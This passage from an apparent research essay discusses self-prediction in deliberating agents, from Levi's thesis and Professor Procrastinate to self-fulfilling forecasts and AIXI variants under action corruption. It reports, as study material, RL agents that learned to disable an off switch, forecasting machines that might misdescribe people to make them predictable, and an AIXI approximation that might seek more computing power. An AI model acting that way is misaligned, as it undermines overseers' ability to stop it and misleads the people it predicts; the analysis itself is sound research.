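Taking the bet and choosing tea is best at any price below 5, so the person is willing to pay up to the whole stake, which is a betting rate of 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the person is certain to choose tea. By the weak thesis, coffee was then never an option. The same argument eliminates every inferior option from every decision, leaving a theory of rational choice nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the person has a probability for choosing tea, though he doesn't claim that having one would be incoherent. His argument assumes that probabilities are betting rates and that principles of choice should sometimes exclude an option.

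The first assumption is doubtful, because a bet can change the choice it is about. Suppose the bookmaker offers a bet on coffee that costs 1 and pays 5. Coffee with the bet is worth 7 + 5 − 1 = 11, which beats tea at 10, so a person who had been sure of having tea will bet on coffee and win. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue on similar grounds that in one sense degrees of belief can't be betting rates. Levi could agree, since he grants that someone deliberating may have a betting rate that doesn't measure how likely they think the act is. But he considers a probability useless for deliberation if it can't be used to calculate the value of a bet.

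Rabinowicz's 2002 paper *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* examines this argument and suggests that people can predict their own choices while deliberating. One of his objections, which Levi quotes, concerns people who doubt that they will go through with the act. Someone who pays 4.99 for a bet that returns 5 if they choose tea stands to gain a penny or lose 4.99, so even a slight doubt about choosing tea should put them off. Levi answers that a person with this doubt doesn't have "take the bet and choose tea" as an option, because an option is something a person can carry out by choosing it. Without that control, their only options are to take the bet or refuse it, and they may assign whatever probability they like to choosing tea.

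A module without control is in this position. Suppose someone offers it a bet that costs 0.90 and pays 1 if the robot holds its fire at the hologram. If the module believes that it operates the laser, it will think it has four options and will take the bet at any price below 1, because it intends to hold fire. But it can only take the bet or refuse it. The robot holds its fire on one visit in twenty, so the module loses an average of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 each time. Levi's thesis is consistent with the module giving the shot a probability of 0.95, because the module isn't choosing whether to shoot.

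Spohn argues more simply that the probability of an act is no help in deciding whether to do it, because people choose the act they like most, however likely it is. White explains why with the example of someone deciding whether to get out of bed. Suppose they think they will probably stay there and take this as a reason to get up. As they become persuaded, staying in bed becomes less likely, so they lose their reason to get up. AIXI, the theoretical agent mentioned earlier, also plans its actions without predicting them.

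James Joyce accepts that the likelihood of an act has no bearing on whether it is advisable, but he lets deliberating agents have beliefs about what they will do. Liu and Price explain that he represents partly formed intentions as a special, self-justifying kind of belief. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that these beliefs are so closely tied to the causes of the acts that agents can create evidence which outweighs earlier correlations. Agents are therefore free to believe what they want about their own actions. That freedom requires a working connection between belief and act. The robot's module has no such connection to the laser, so it would be wrong if it believed what it wanted about the laser.

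Alan Hájek rejects the thesis outright in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He objects that gaps in a person's probabilities would spread to other events. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then he can't have a probability for her worrying either. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may estimate what the man will choose but he may not, even though he has better evidence.

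Liu and Price reply that such gaps in a person's opinions are common. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident now. If she expects the butler to strike again if he is guilty, her opinion about whether he will strike again is unsettled too. Deliberating about what to do is another way of updating one's opinions, so we should not be surprised if it leaves similar gaps.

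Whether an agent has to have these gaps may depend on how it works. Liu and Price imagine two machines that choose at random. Partial Dice Head tosses an internal coin and can consider evidence about the result during the toss. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its central processor and tosses that. It can't consider anything until the processor is back in place. If people resemble Total Dice Head, they can't predict while they are deciding, but better engineering would solve the problem.

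Liu and Price think Moran's account gives a deeper reason. A hotel proprietor asks a guest who is ordering breakfast whether the guest will have toast today, and also whether the guest *expects* to order it. The guest can answer the second question only by answering the first, because in that setting the two amount to the same question. A phone in the guest's pocket could meanwhile predict the order from past breakfasts. Liu and Price answer that the phone isn't part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for the guest's decision. They don't object to calling the guest and phone together an "extended agent", but accept that their thesis wouldn't apply to it.

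An agent with a separate modelling part is an extended agent of this kind. While its acting part is still choosing, its modelling part can predict that the agent will order toast. Levi, Liu and Price have no reason to object, because their thesis applies to a modelling part only if that part also makes the choice.

### Professor Procrastinate

Even for the part that chooses, the thesis applies only to the choice it is making now. White points out that people can use predictions about their later choices, and often have to. The best-known case is Professor Procrastinate, whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. An editor invites him to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining and leaving the work to someone else.

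Suppose a review is worth 10, declining 4, and accepting without delivering 0. If the professor would write the review with probability q, accepting is worth 10q, so he should accept only if q is above 0.4. He might estimate q by asking himself whether the review is worth writing. It plainly is, so he sets q at 0.9, values accepting at 9, and accepts. If he instead consults his record and finds that he delivers one review in ten, accepting is worth only 1 and he declines, even though his reasons for writing the review are just as good.

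The same professor accepts the work and later avoids it, but Hieronymi remarks that in such cases it is as if one were counting on someone other than the mind now making the plans. In March, the professor is modelling the person who will act in June. He can decide in advance to write in June, but the decision may not last.

Actualists think what the professor ought to do depends on what he would do after accepting, whereas possibilists think it depends on what he could do. Another objection, which White takes from Berislav Marušić, is that predicting one's own free choice is a way of evading it, so the professor is treating the review as though it were not up to him. White replies that the professor only accepts that he can't settle the matter *now*, since he would probably abandon any resolution he made. He can accept this and still hold himself responsible for what he does in June.

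White thinks people can misuse an accurate self-prediction. In his example, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it, though Pierre never promised to. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly tell someone eventually, so he concludes that he may as well tell it now, while it will impress the popular crowd. If we only compare expected values, Pierre seems to be right, because telling the secret for some benefit is better than telling it for none.

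Suppose someone would like to phone their mother on Mother's Day but predicts that they will say something cruel, so they send an email instead. Like Pierre, they settle for second best because they expect to behave badly, yet only Pierre seems to be making an excuse. According to White, this is because the wish to spare the mother's feelings is also a reason for the best course, a kind phone call, whereas Pierre's wish to impress people is a reason against his best course, keeping quiet. Pierre's duty to his friend had already outweighed that wish. Under White's proposed "anti-opportunism constraint", people who expect to fall short may justify a second-best choice only by reasons that don't compete with doing the best thing. Professor Procrastinate meets this constraint if he declines so that the editor can find a reliable reviewer, but not if he declines because he would like the afternoon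 free.

The constraint permits Pierre to reveal the secret in some circumstances. White allows him to tell it now if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm. Hieronymi agrees with White about both cases but explains the difference another way. She sees no special problem in treating one's own weakness as a reason. She thinks Pierre's mistake in the first case is to act on the kind of reason he already considers a poor one for revealing the secret later.

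White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack because she thinks she will probably relapse and a new pack costs $10. Her thrift doesn't compete with quitting, so the constraint permits it. But having cigarettes in the house makes a relapse more likely, so acting on her prediction helps make it true.

The professor could use the same kind of influence to his advantage. Hieronymi suggests that he raise the stakes with a side bet on finishing the review. If the bet raised his chance of writing it from 0.1 to 0.7, his old forecast would no longer apply, and accepting the review would be worth 7 minus whatever the bet cost him.

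### Forecasts that change the action

A forecast can also affect the action directly. Someone who expects to freeze on stage may become nervous enough to freeze. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. The psychologist Steven Sherman later found such an effect in people's forecasts about themselves.

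Suppose, with invented figures, that the modelling part forecasts a probability p that the agent will help someone, and that the acting part then helps with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

A forecast of 0.8 is too high because it produces a chance of 0.6, and a forecast of 0.1 is too low because it produces a chance of 0.25. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if it equals the chance it produces. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, the only self-consistent forecast.

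The formula is the same as 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × p. Half the weight goes to the acting part's habit, which is to help 40% of the time, and half to the forecast. If we call the weight on the forecast k, the chance of helping is (1 − k) × 0.4 + k × p, and the forecast misses by (1 − k) × (p − 0.4). A forecast of 0.8 then does as follows:

| Influence of the forecast (k) | Chance of helping | Error | Self-consistent forecasts |
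|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | any |

When the modelling part has no influence on behaviour, as in Alexander's robot, the gap between forecast and behaviour reflects its full mistake. As the influence grows, the mistake becomes harder to detect. The modelling part would need about 24 observations at k = 0.5, and about 460 at k = 0.9, for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

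If a forecast completely controls the action, it comes true whatever it is. The modelling part then can't choose between forecasts by their accuracy, because forecasting a 0.1 chance of helping would be as accurate as forecasting a 0.9 chance. It has to choose on some other basis, such as whether helping is a good idea, so the forecast works as a decision about whether to help. This is why an agent whose decisions control what it does can know what it will do by deciding.

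In this example, a wrong self-model's influence makes it entirely true only at k = 1. Other kinds of influence can do this even when they are weaker. Suppose someone speaks up in 90% of meetings if they think it more likely than not that they will, and in 10% otherwise. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 are then both self-consistent. A person who has always expected to stay silent will have spoken in one meeting in ten. A forecast of 0.9 would look absurd given that record, but it would be correct if they came to believe it.

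A modelling part may also reach a self-consistent forecast by correcting its errors, each time adopting the last result as its next forecast. Under the original formula, a forecast that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45 as it approaches 0.4. At k = 0.9, halving the error takes about seven rounds. The method never settles for a contrary agent that acts with probability 1 − p, because a forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.2 and then back to 0.8.

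These loops also arise within a single piece of planning. In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that planning and prediction are distinct mental processes, even if human brains reuse some predictive machinery to send control signals. Another partly disagreed, using the example of writing a blog post. A writer can't compare every possible post, so they decide on one piece at a time. To choose between writing for readers like Alice and readers like Bob, they have to predict whether the post will contain a certain idea. When they reach the idea itself, they have to decide whether to include it. The writer therefore alternates between deciding whether to include the idea and predicting whether they will. If the idea suits Alice and not Bob, there may be two self-consistent plans, one for Alice with the idea and one for Bob without it. Predicting which plan they will end up with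 doesn't tell the writer which would make the better post.

Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) applies the problem to a machine built to make forecasts. People ask it questions and act on its answers, so the answers can affect what happens. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine wouldn't produce self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered a prize for objections. His machine has a separate model of itself, in which it appears as one more object that seems to make accurate predictions. He argued that it can't take its own answer into account while it is still working that answer out. Demski replied that the machine might become fairly predictable to itself and so have good guesses about what it would say. Another reader doubted that the separation would last, because training favours simple models and a machine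 that used the same machinery to predict and to represent itself would avoid storing the information twice. Maxwell answered that a predictor doesn't automatically know how it works, any more than people understand neuroscience because they have brains.

A further objection was that training would select for machines that find fixed points, since their predictions come true. This depends on how the training measures error. Suppose it uses the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the agent helps and 0 if it doesn't. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the expected error is

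f(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − f(p)) × p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

The self-consistent forecast of 0.4 has an expected error of 0.24, while a forecast of 0 has an expected error of only 0.20. The forecast of 0 is false, because an agent given it still helps one time in five. Its error is lower because it makes the agent's behaviour less variable and so easier to predict. Training for low error could therefore favour a machine that misdescribes people in a way that makes them more predictable. The reader who raised the objection agreed that a machine trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, would probably not search for fixed points.

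Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, concedes that a machine could arrive at fixed points without modelling its own workings. It might believe only that a certain predictor is always right. While composing a story about the future, it would notice that the predictor's forecast changed events, revise the forecast to match, and repeat this until the forecast and the events agreed. The predictor could be the machine itself or another machine.

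Maxwell's suggested remedy is to ask what will happen if everyone ignores the answer. That question has a definite answer, but it isn't always the one listeners need. Suppose the person in the meetings speaks up 40% of the time without a forecast. The correct answer to Maxwell's question is then 40%. If they hear this and take it as a forecast about themselves, they will conclude that they probably won't speak, and their chance of speaking will fall to 10%.

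## Planning agents whose chosen actions are altered

Many methods of planning several steps ahead assume that the agent will take the best available action at each step. Such a plan goes wrong if something changes an action after the agent has chosen it. Faulty hardware or a person taking over the controls may cause this, but the simplest case is an agent that sometimes moves at random to learn.

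### The cliff

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a textbook on programs that learn from reward, describes a walker that must cross a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. A cliff fills the bottom row between the two corners. The walker loses 1 point for each step, but if it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 and returns to the start. It explores on one step in ten by picking one of the four directions at random. Otherwise it takes the direction that currently has the highest estimated value.

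Weatherwax's (2007) program for this task uses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The shortest route follows the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a route along the top row takes 17.

Sutton and Barto compare two ways of learning the task. Both keep a table with a value Q(s, a) for taking action a on square s, and after each step they move the entry for that step part of the way towards a target. If the step earns reward r and leads to square s′, the targets are

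Q-learning: r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the walker takes next.

Q-learning values each step as if the best action will follow. SARSA uses the action that does follow, which is sometimes a random one.

Consider a square beside the cliff, ten steps from the goal. Moving right is worth −10 if the walker makes only the best moves from then on. Moving up or left is worth −12. Stepping off the cliff is worth −113, because the walker loses 100 points and then has the whole 13-step route ahead of it. Q-learning values the square at −10. But the exploring walker moves right with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025. Even if it explored on this square and nowhere else, the square would be worth

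0.925 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−12) + 0.025 × (−113) = −12.7.

The edge route saves four steps, but the expected penalty from falling at just two squares beside the cliff is larger than that saving. The route passes ten such squares, and the start square also borders the cliff. If we ignore the detours that other random moves cause, the walker falls at least once on about 24% of its crossings (1 − 0.975¹¹).

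Q-learning settles on the edge route and occasionally falls. SARSA learns to go through the upper part of the grid, so it collects more reward while the walker is exploring. If exploration gradually stopped, both methods would end up on the edge route. Q-learning's table is therefore correct for a walker that never explores, but it overestimates the reward that this exploring walker will collect.

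### Other changes to the action

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the comparison to any rule that changes an agent's choices. They prove that under any such rule, Q-learning learns the best policy for a world in which nothing changes its actions, provided it keeps trying every action in every situation. SARSA's values reflect changes to later actions but not to the current one, because its value for "go right" is the value of actually going right. They also consider a version of SARSA that uses the next action from the agent's intended policy instead of the one actually taken. Its values, like Q-learning's, don't reflect the changes at all.

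They tested the methods on a task in which an agent can drink a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky gives a small reward, but afterwards the agent often moves at random, which makes the goal harder to reach. After 100 million training steps, agents trained with Q-learning or the second version of SARSA drank the whisky, while those trained with ordinary SARSA avoided it. Agents trained with an evolutionary method also avoided it. This method compares whole policies by their total reward, so it accounts for the reward lost to random moves without needing information about what causes them.

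Designers sometimes want an agent to ignore changes to its actions. In another task, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone, whereas ordinary SARSA and the evolutionary method disabled it. No method behaved well in both tasks.

Langlois and Everitt point out that the designer can choose what the agent records. If the whisky agent recorded the move it chose instead of the move it made, its stumbling would become part of how the world responds to its choices, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change to the agent's action depends on what it chooses in its present situation, and not on what its policy would do in other situations.

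### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an agent separate from its environment. The agent sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen.

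At step t, AIXI chooses the action

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

- The percept eₜ is what the environment returns after action aₜ. It consists of an observation and a reward rₜ.
- The last step that AIXI plans for is m, so rₜ + … + rₘ is all the reward still to come.
- ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability AIXI gives to a sequence of percepts if it takes those actions. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, which have no probabilities of their own.
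- Each Σ adds up the possible percepts at one step, weighted by their probabilities.
- Each max selects the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible, and argmax returns the best action for the present step.

The probabilities come from a mixture of hypotheses about the environment:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ(ν) 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

Here ν is one hypothesis and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. A hypothesis that gave the past percepts a low probability contributes little to the sum, and this is how AIXI learns. The mixture contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The program's estimates get ever closer to the true values, but there may be no way to compute how close they are. No computer could carry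 out the full calculation. Wyeth and Hutter explain that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the mixture, so its hypotheses can't include a copy of itself.

AIXI has no separate part that predicts its actions. It assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, because its planning formula takes a maximum over actions at each one. Q-learning's target uses a maximum in the same way. An agent that predicted its later actions would replace each maximum with an average of the values of the actions it might take, weighted by their probabilities.

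### The radioactive room

Action corruption is a change to the chosen action before it takes effect. AIXI's formula has no term for it. Nate Soares tried to expose a weakness of this kind with a game in which an agent can crack open a box of prizes by doing a long computation, but the box destroys the prizes if it senses heat from the agent. He argued that AIXI would fail at this game because it doesn't understand that hardware does its thinking. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, finds the example unconvincing, since an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn from experience which of them coincide with heat. He suggests that the harder case is one in which overheating makes the agent do things it didn't choose.

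Wyeth credits a simpler version to Samuel Alexander (not the Alexander who wrote about the blue-minimizing robot). A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, planning to "just behave properly" this time. It plans its decisions instead of predicting them, which Wyeth describes as deliberation crowding out prediction, so it never learns to expect the misbehaviour.

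To put invented numbers on this, suppose the robot earns 10 points for behaving properly in the room, loses 20 for misbehaving, and gets nothing if it stays outside. It always chooses to behave, but the radiation turns half of those choices into misbehaviour. AIXI takes the better of the two actions and values a visit at

max(10, −20) = 10.

The robot actually gets

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

on average. Every visit confirms what AIXI believes about the room, because proper behaviour does earn 10 and misbehaviour does cost 20. The robot could make a hundred visits, lose about 500 points, and still expect to gain 10 on the next one.

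Engineers could keep the robot out of the room by giving it an 11-point penalty for entering, as pain keeps people away from things that injure them. But they would have to know about the danger first, and the robot would still stay out after someone had shielded the room.

### Two ways to continue from an altered history

The robot's record now contains actions it would never have chosen. AIXI's definition doesn't determine what the robot should do next, because a policy that gets the most reward from the start can do anything after a history it never produces.

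In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) call a history possible for an agent if every action in it is the one the agent would have taken. Two agents are traditionally equivalent if they act alike on every possible history, so they can differ only on impossible ones. In one example, the first agent always does *a*. The second also does *a*, except that it does *b* after one particular history in which it has already done *b*. Neither agent would reach that history by its own choices, so the two are indistinguishable in an ordinary environment. The difference matters only if the environment simulates the agents in impossible situations or, as in the radioactive room, something else puts them there.

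AIXI has at least two natural extensions to impossible histories. The simpler one accepts the recorded actions and plans the best continuation from there. It treats the past actions as someone else's mistakes, which show how the environment responds to each action but not which actions AIXI will take. The robot that keeps returning to the room works this way.

The other extension, which Wyeth credits to himself and Hutter, recalculates what AIXI would have chosen. He now calls it hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation. Let π be AIXI's policy, with some fixed way of breaking ties so that it always gives a single action. The recomputed choices a* depend only on the percepts e:

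a*₁ = π(empty history)

a*ₜ(e) = π(a*₁ e₁ a*₂ e₂ … a*ₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁).

Each recomputed choice feeds into the next. After a history in which the recorded actions were a′₁, a′₂ and so on, the extended policy is

π_off(a′₁ e₁ … a′ₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁) = a*ₜ(e).

The recorded actions have dropped out. The agent plans as if it had made its own choices all along and the environment had responded to those choices with the percepts it remembers. Two visits to the radioactive room then teach the two agents different things:

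| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +10 | −20 | |
| Action, if the agent accepts the record | Behaved | Misbehaved | Misbehaving costs 20 |
| Action, if the agent recomputes | Behaved | Behaved | Choosing to behave can cost 20 |

Suppose the recomputing robot starts with a probability of 0.9 that the room is safe and 0.1 that the room spoils half its choices. It values the first visit at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5 and goes in. It keeps returning until it first misbehaves. That can't happen in a safe room, so the value of another visit falls to −5 and the robot stays out. If the room does spoil choices, the robot makes two visits on average and loses an average of 10 points in all.

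Recomputing can also correct for a consistent fault. If someone crosses the wires in a robot's steering, choosing left makes it turn right. A robot that accepts the record sees that it turned right and ended up on the right, as expected, so it still chooses left when it wants to go left. A recomputing robot finds that choosing left takes it right, so it chooses right to go left.

Neither robot attributes the misbehaviour to its chooser, and in one sense this is correct, because both choosers would have behaved properly. The recomputing robot still forecasts correctly because it counts the bad outcomes when it estimates what its choices lead to. The other robot dismisses them, much as the blue-minimizing robot's module dismissed the hologram shots as glitches.

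If that module recomputed its choices, it would discover in the hologram room that the laser fires regardless of what the module decides. It couldn't have learned this from the blue drums, because recomputing helps only once the choice and the action differ.

Accepting the record of past actions is better if someone else really did choose them. Suppose engineers steer the robot by remote control for a day to show it round the site. A robot that accepts the record can learn where each turn leads. A robot that recomputes its past actions replaces the engineers' turns with the ones it would have made. Unless it can see which way it turned, it will then try to explain why choosing left sometimes led to the stairs and sometimes to the lift.

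Alexander and colleagues describe another use of the same comparison, a "reality check" in which an agent freezes if its recorded actions don't match its own policy. After misbehaving in the room, a robot with this check would stop planning its next visit there, but it would also stop cleaning.

### The equivalence theorem

The theorem about the recomputing agent shows that moving the corruption into the environment does not change what the agent experiences. The real environment, μ, responds to the actions that take effect. The rule that alters actions is f, where f(a′ᵢ | a′₁…a′ᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, e₁…eᵢ₋₁) is the probability that a chosen aᵢ becomes a′ᵢ, given the earlier altered actions and percepts. In the radioactive room, f changes "behave" to "misbehave" with probability one half.

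Now imagine a larger environment, μ_f, that contains the corruption. It receives the agent's choice, alters it according to f, passes the result to μ, and returns the percept that μ produces. The probability that it returns a given sequence of percepts is

μ_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ(a′) μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) · ∏ᵢ f(a′ᵢ | a′₁…a′ᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, e₁…eᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every sequence of altered actions. The theorem is that

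Σ(a′) P(a′, e | π_off altered by f, in μ) = P(a*(e), e | π unaltered, in μ_f).

In the real environment, the recomputing agent with corrupted actions receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would in the larger environment, where nothing interferes with its choices. Percepts include rewards, so the two agents also receive the same reward on average.

The proof relies on the fact that the recomputing agent's choice at step i, a*ᵢ(e), depends only on the percepts and not on the altered actions. The probability of a′ and e together is therefore μ(e ‖ a′) multiplied by the f terms, with a*ᵢ(e) as the choice in each. Summing over all a′ gives μ_f(e ‖ a*(e)), by the definition of μ_f. Ordinary AIXI in the larger environment makes the same choices with certainty, so this is also the probability on the right-hand side. The proof fails for the agent that accepts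 the record, because that agent's choices change with a′.

The result holds for any deterministic policy, not just AIXI's. If a policy chose at random, the agent couldn't reconstruct its earlier choices from the percepts alone.

The equation also holds for any f, computable or not. But ordinary AIXI can be expected to learn about the larger environment only if that environment is among its hypotheses (realizability), which is the case if programs can approximate both μ and f in the required way. Even then, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will get as much reward as possible. If the agent starts with bad guesses about the larger environment, it will get as little reward as AIXI would there.

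The agent doesn't need to observe the altered actions, because the theorem sums over all possible sequences of them. In the radioactive room, the rewards alone reveal the corruption. If the percepts also show the agent exactly what it did, as a mirror or a joint sensor might, each sequence of percepts is compatible with only one sequence of altered actions. The sum then has a single term, so the equation holds for each complete history of altered actions and percepts.

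The agent does need an accurate memory of its percepts. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose environment can rewrite their memories. They observe that if a record contains an action the agent would never have taken, the agent can prove that the record is false. In the radioactive room, the record would be true and the action corrupted, so an agent can't tell from such a mismatch whether its memory or its action was altered.

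A record without mismatches can also be false. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the agent's memory grow for some steps, then cuts it back and changes the last remaining observation. The agent never notices, however often this happens, because it would have taken every action that remains in the record. They also argue, without a full proof, that a reward-seeking agent can be deceived by false memories even if it can use a reliable clock to check how long the record should be. In some environments such an agent stops exploring and becomes predictable, and the environment can then make up a past that fits its policy. A recomputing agent would be just as vulnerable, since it would reconstruct its own choices incorrectly from false percepts.

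Recomputing is also slow, because on its thousandth step the agent has to work out its 999 earlier choices before it makes the next one. A practical robot would do better to record each choice as it made it, as Langlois and Everitt's remedy requires, provided that radiation couldn't damage the record.

### What the recomputing agent cannot represent

Hardened AIXI can learn that its chosen actions are altered in certain rooms, but it can't represent that a machine in the world produces its choices. Its hypotheses still treat those choices as external inputs, and none of them contains a process as hard to compute as AIXI.

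Hardened AIXI may be able to protect its hardware without believing that the hardware produces its choices. A well-known objection to AIXI is that it might drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, since it doesn't know that its head does its thinking. Suppose engineers first tamper with its hardware in small, harmless ways while it watches the results. An agent that accepts the record would attribute the odd actions to the friend with the controller. Hardened AIXI would learn that disturbing the hardware makes its choices fail, and the simplest physical laws that fit the tests would probably also predict that crushing the hardware would make them fail for good. It could then avoid the anvil. This argument is informal, and it assumes that the engineers run their tests before the robot has access to an anvil.

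Learning physics should not lead the agent to decide that its choices do nothing, even though the hardware determines what the robot does. To predict the robot's actions from the hardware, a hypothesis would have to predict AIXI. Suppose, for illustration, that the best physical hypothesis gives each action a probability of 0.9, while the hypothesis that the robot does whatever the agent chooses gives it a probability of 1. After 100 actions without tampering, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 38,000 in favour of the agent being in control. When tampering does occur, the evidence shifts toward the physical hypothesis in those cases, where the agent has in fact lost control.

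The agent can describe damage to itself as a departure from its recomputed choices, but it has no way to describe an improvement in how it chooses, because those choices are already the best it can find. An actual machine would only approximate AIXI. If someone gave it a faster processor, it would recompute its old choices, find that many of them differed from what it had done, and might attribute the difference to corruption. It might even conclude that more computing power prevents corruption and start seeking more. The theorem doesn't settle whether it would do this, which depends on how the approximation improves as its computing power grows.

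Hardened AIXI's plans still contain the max operators, so it can expect a chosen action to be altered, but it can't doubt that it will choose the best action when the time comes. Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI can doubt this because they learn probabilities for their own actions.

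## Agents that learn to predict their own actions

AIXI learns about its environment from everything it observes, but it doesn't learn from its past actions to predict its later ones. An agent could instead treat its actions as data, looking for patterns in them as it does in its observations, and use those patterns to predict what it will do.

### One predictor for actions and percepts

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as inputs and give probabilities only to percepts. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define and analyse, applies one universal predictor to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so each hypothesis gives probabilities to the actions too. After history h and action a, it predicts the next percept by

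ξ(e | ha) = Σ(ν) w(ν | ha) · ν(e | ha),

where the weight w(ν | ha) is proportional to the hypothesis's starting weight times the probability it gave to everything so far, including a. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, so an action can change what the agent believes about its environment.

Joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, without using the probabilities it assigns to its own later actions. Those probabilities may also be inaccurate. Like AIXI, the agent is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the process that produces its history is not among them. The usual proofs that predictions converge require that it be among them (realizability), so they don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether joint AIXI would at least learn how the environment responds.

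Joint AIXI can fail to learn an environment that merely repeats each action, 0 or 1, back to the agent. AIXI learns this environment quickly because it is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI's total surprise has a fixed limit, however long it runs. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the run of copies shrinks to zero, so its total surprise has no limit.

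Joint AIXI's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so it reserves some probability for the sequence ending. Suppose, with invented figures, that it assigns 0.6 to the correct copy, 0.001 to the wrong bit and 0.399 to the end of the sequence. Solomonoff normalisation divides the first two probabilities by their sum, which raises the probability of the correct copy to 0.6/0.601, or 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter show that this normalised probability approaches 1 in the long run, whatever the actions are. The probability that joint AIXI fails to give the correct copy must therefore be on the sequence ending rather than on the wrong bit.

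Normalisation works for every deterministic environment that keeps responding. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to stochastic environments, but they leave the question open. The proof covers only percepts, so even a normalised joint AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to predict its own actions.

Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one of the troublesome sequences. No program can compute such a sequence, but that doesn't rule it out for joint AIXI, whose choices aren't computable either. Joint AIXI may behave well in every reasonable environment, and Wyeth and Hutter don't claim otherwise.

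### Separate beliefs about policy and environment

Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment, and uses both to choose actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed it in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* as a theoretical counterpart to programs such as MuZero, which search ahead for a good move and train a network to predict the result. The network stores some of the results from earlier searches, so the program doesn't have to search from scratch every time.

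Self-AIXI has a mixture ξ of possible environments ν and a mixture ζ of possible policies π:

ξ(e | ha) = Σ(ν) w(ν | h) · ν(e | ha)

ζ(a | h) = Σ(π) ω(π | h) · π(a | h).

After the agent takes action a and receives percept e, Bayes' rule updates the two sets of weights:

w(ν | hae) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha)

ω(π | hae) = ω(π | h) · π(a | h) / ζ(a | h).

Percepts change only the beliefs about the environment, and actions change only the beliefs about the policy. The mixture ζ is the agent's self-model. The acting part then chooses

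π_S(h) = argmax(a) Q(h, a),

where Q(h, a) is the reward the agent expects if it takes a now and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts. Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. Self-AIXI takes a maximum only over the present action and averages over its predicted actions after that.

Self-AIXI can therefore learn to stay out of the radioactive room. It does so by revising its self-model and learning to expect that it will misbehave, whereas Hardened AIXI revised its beliefs about the room.

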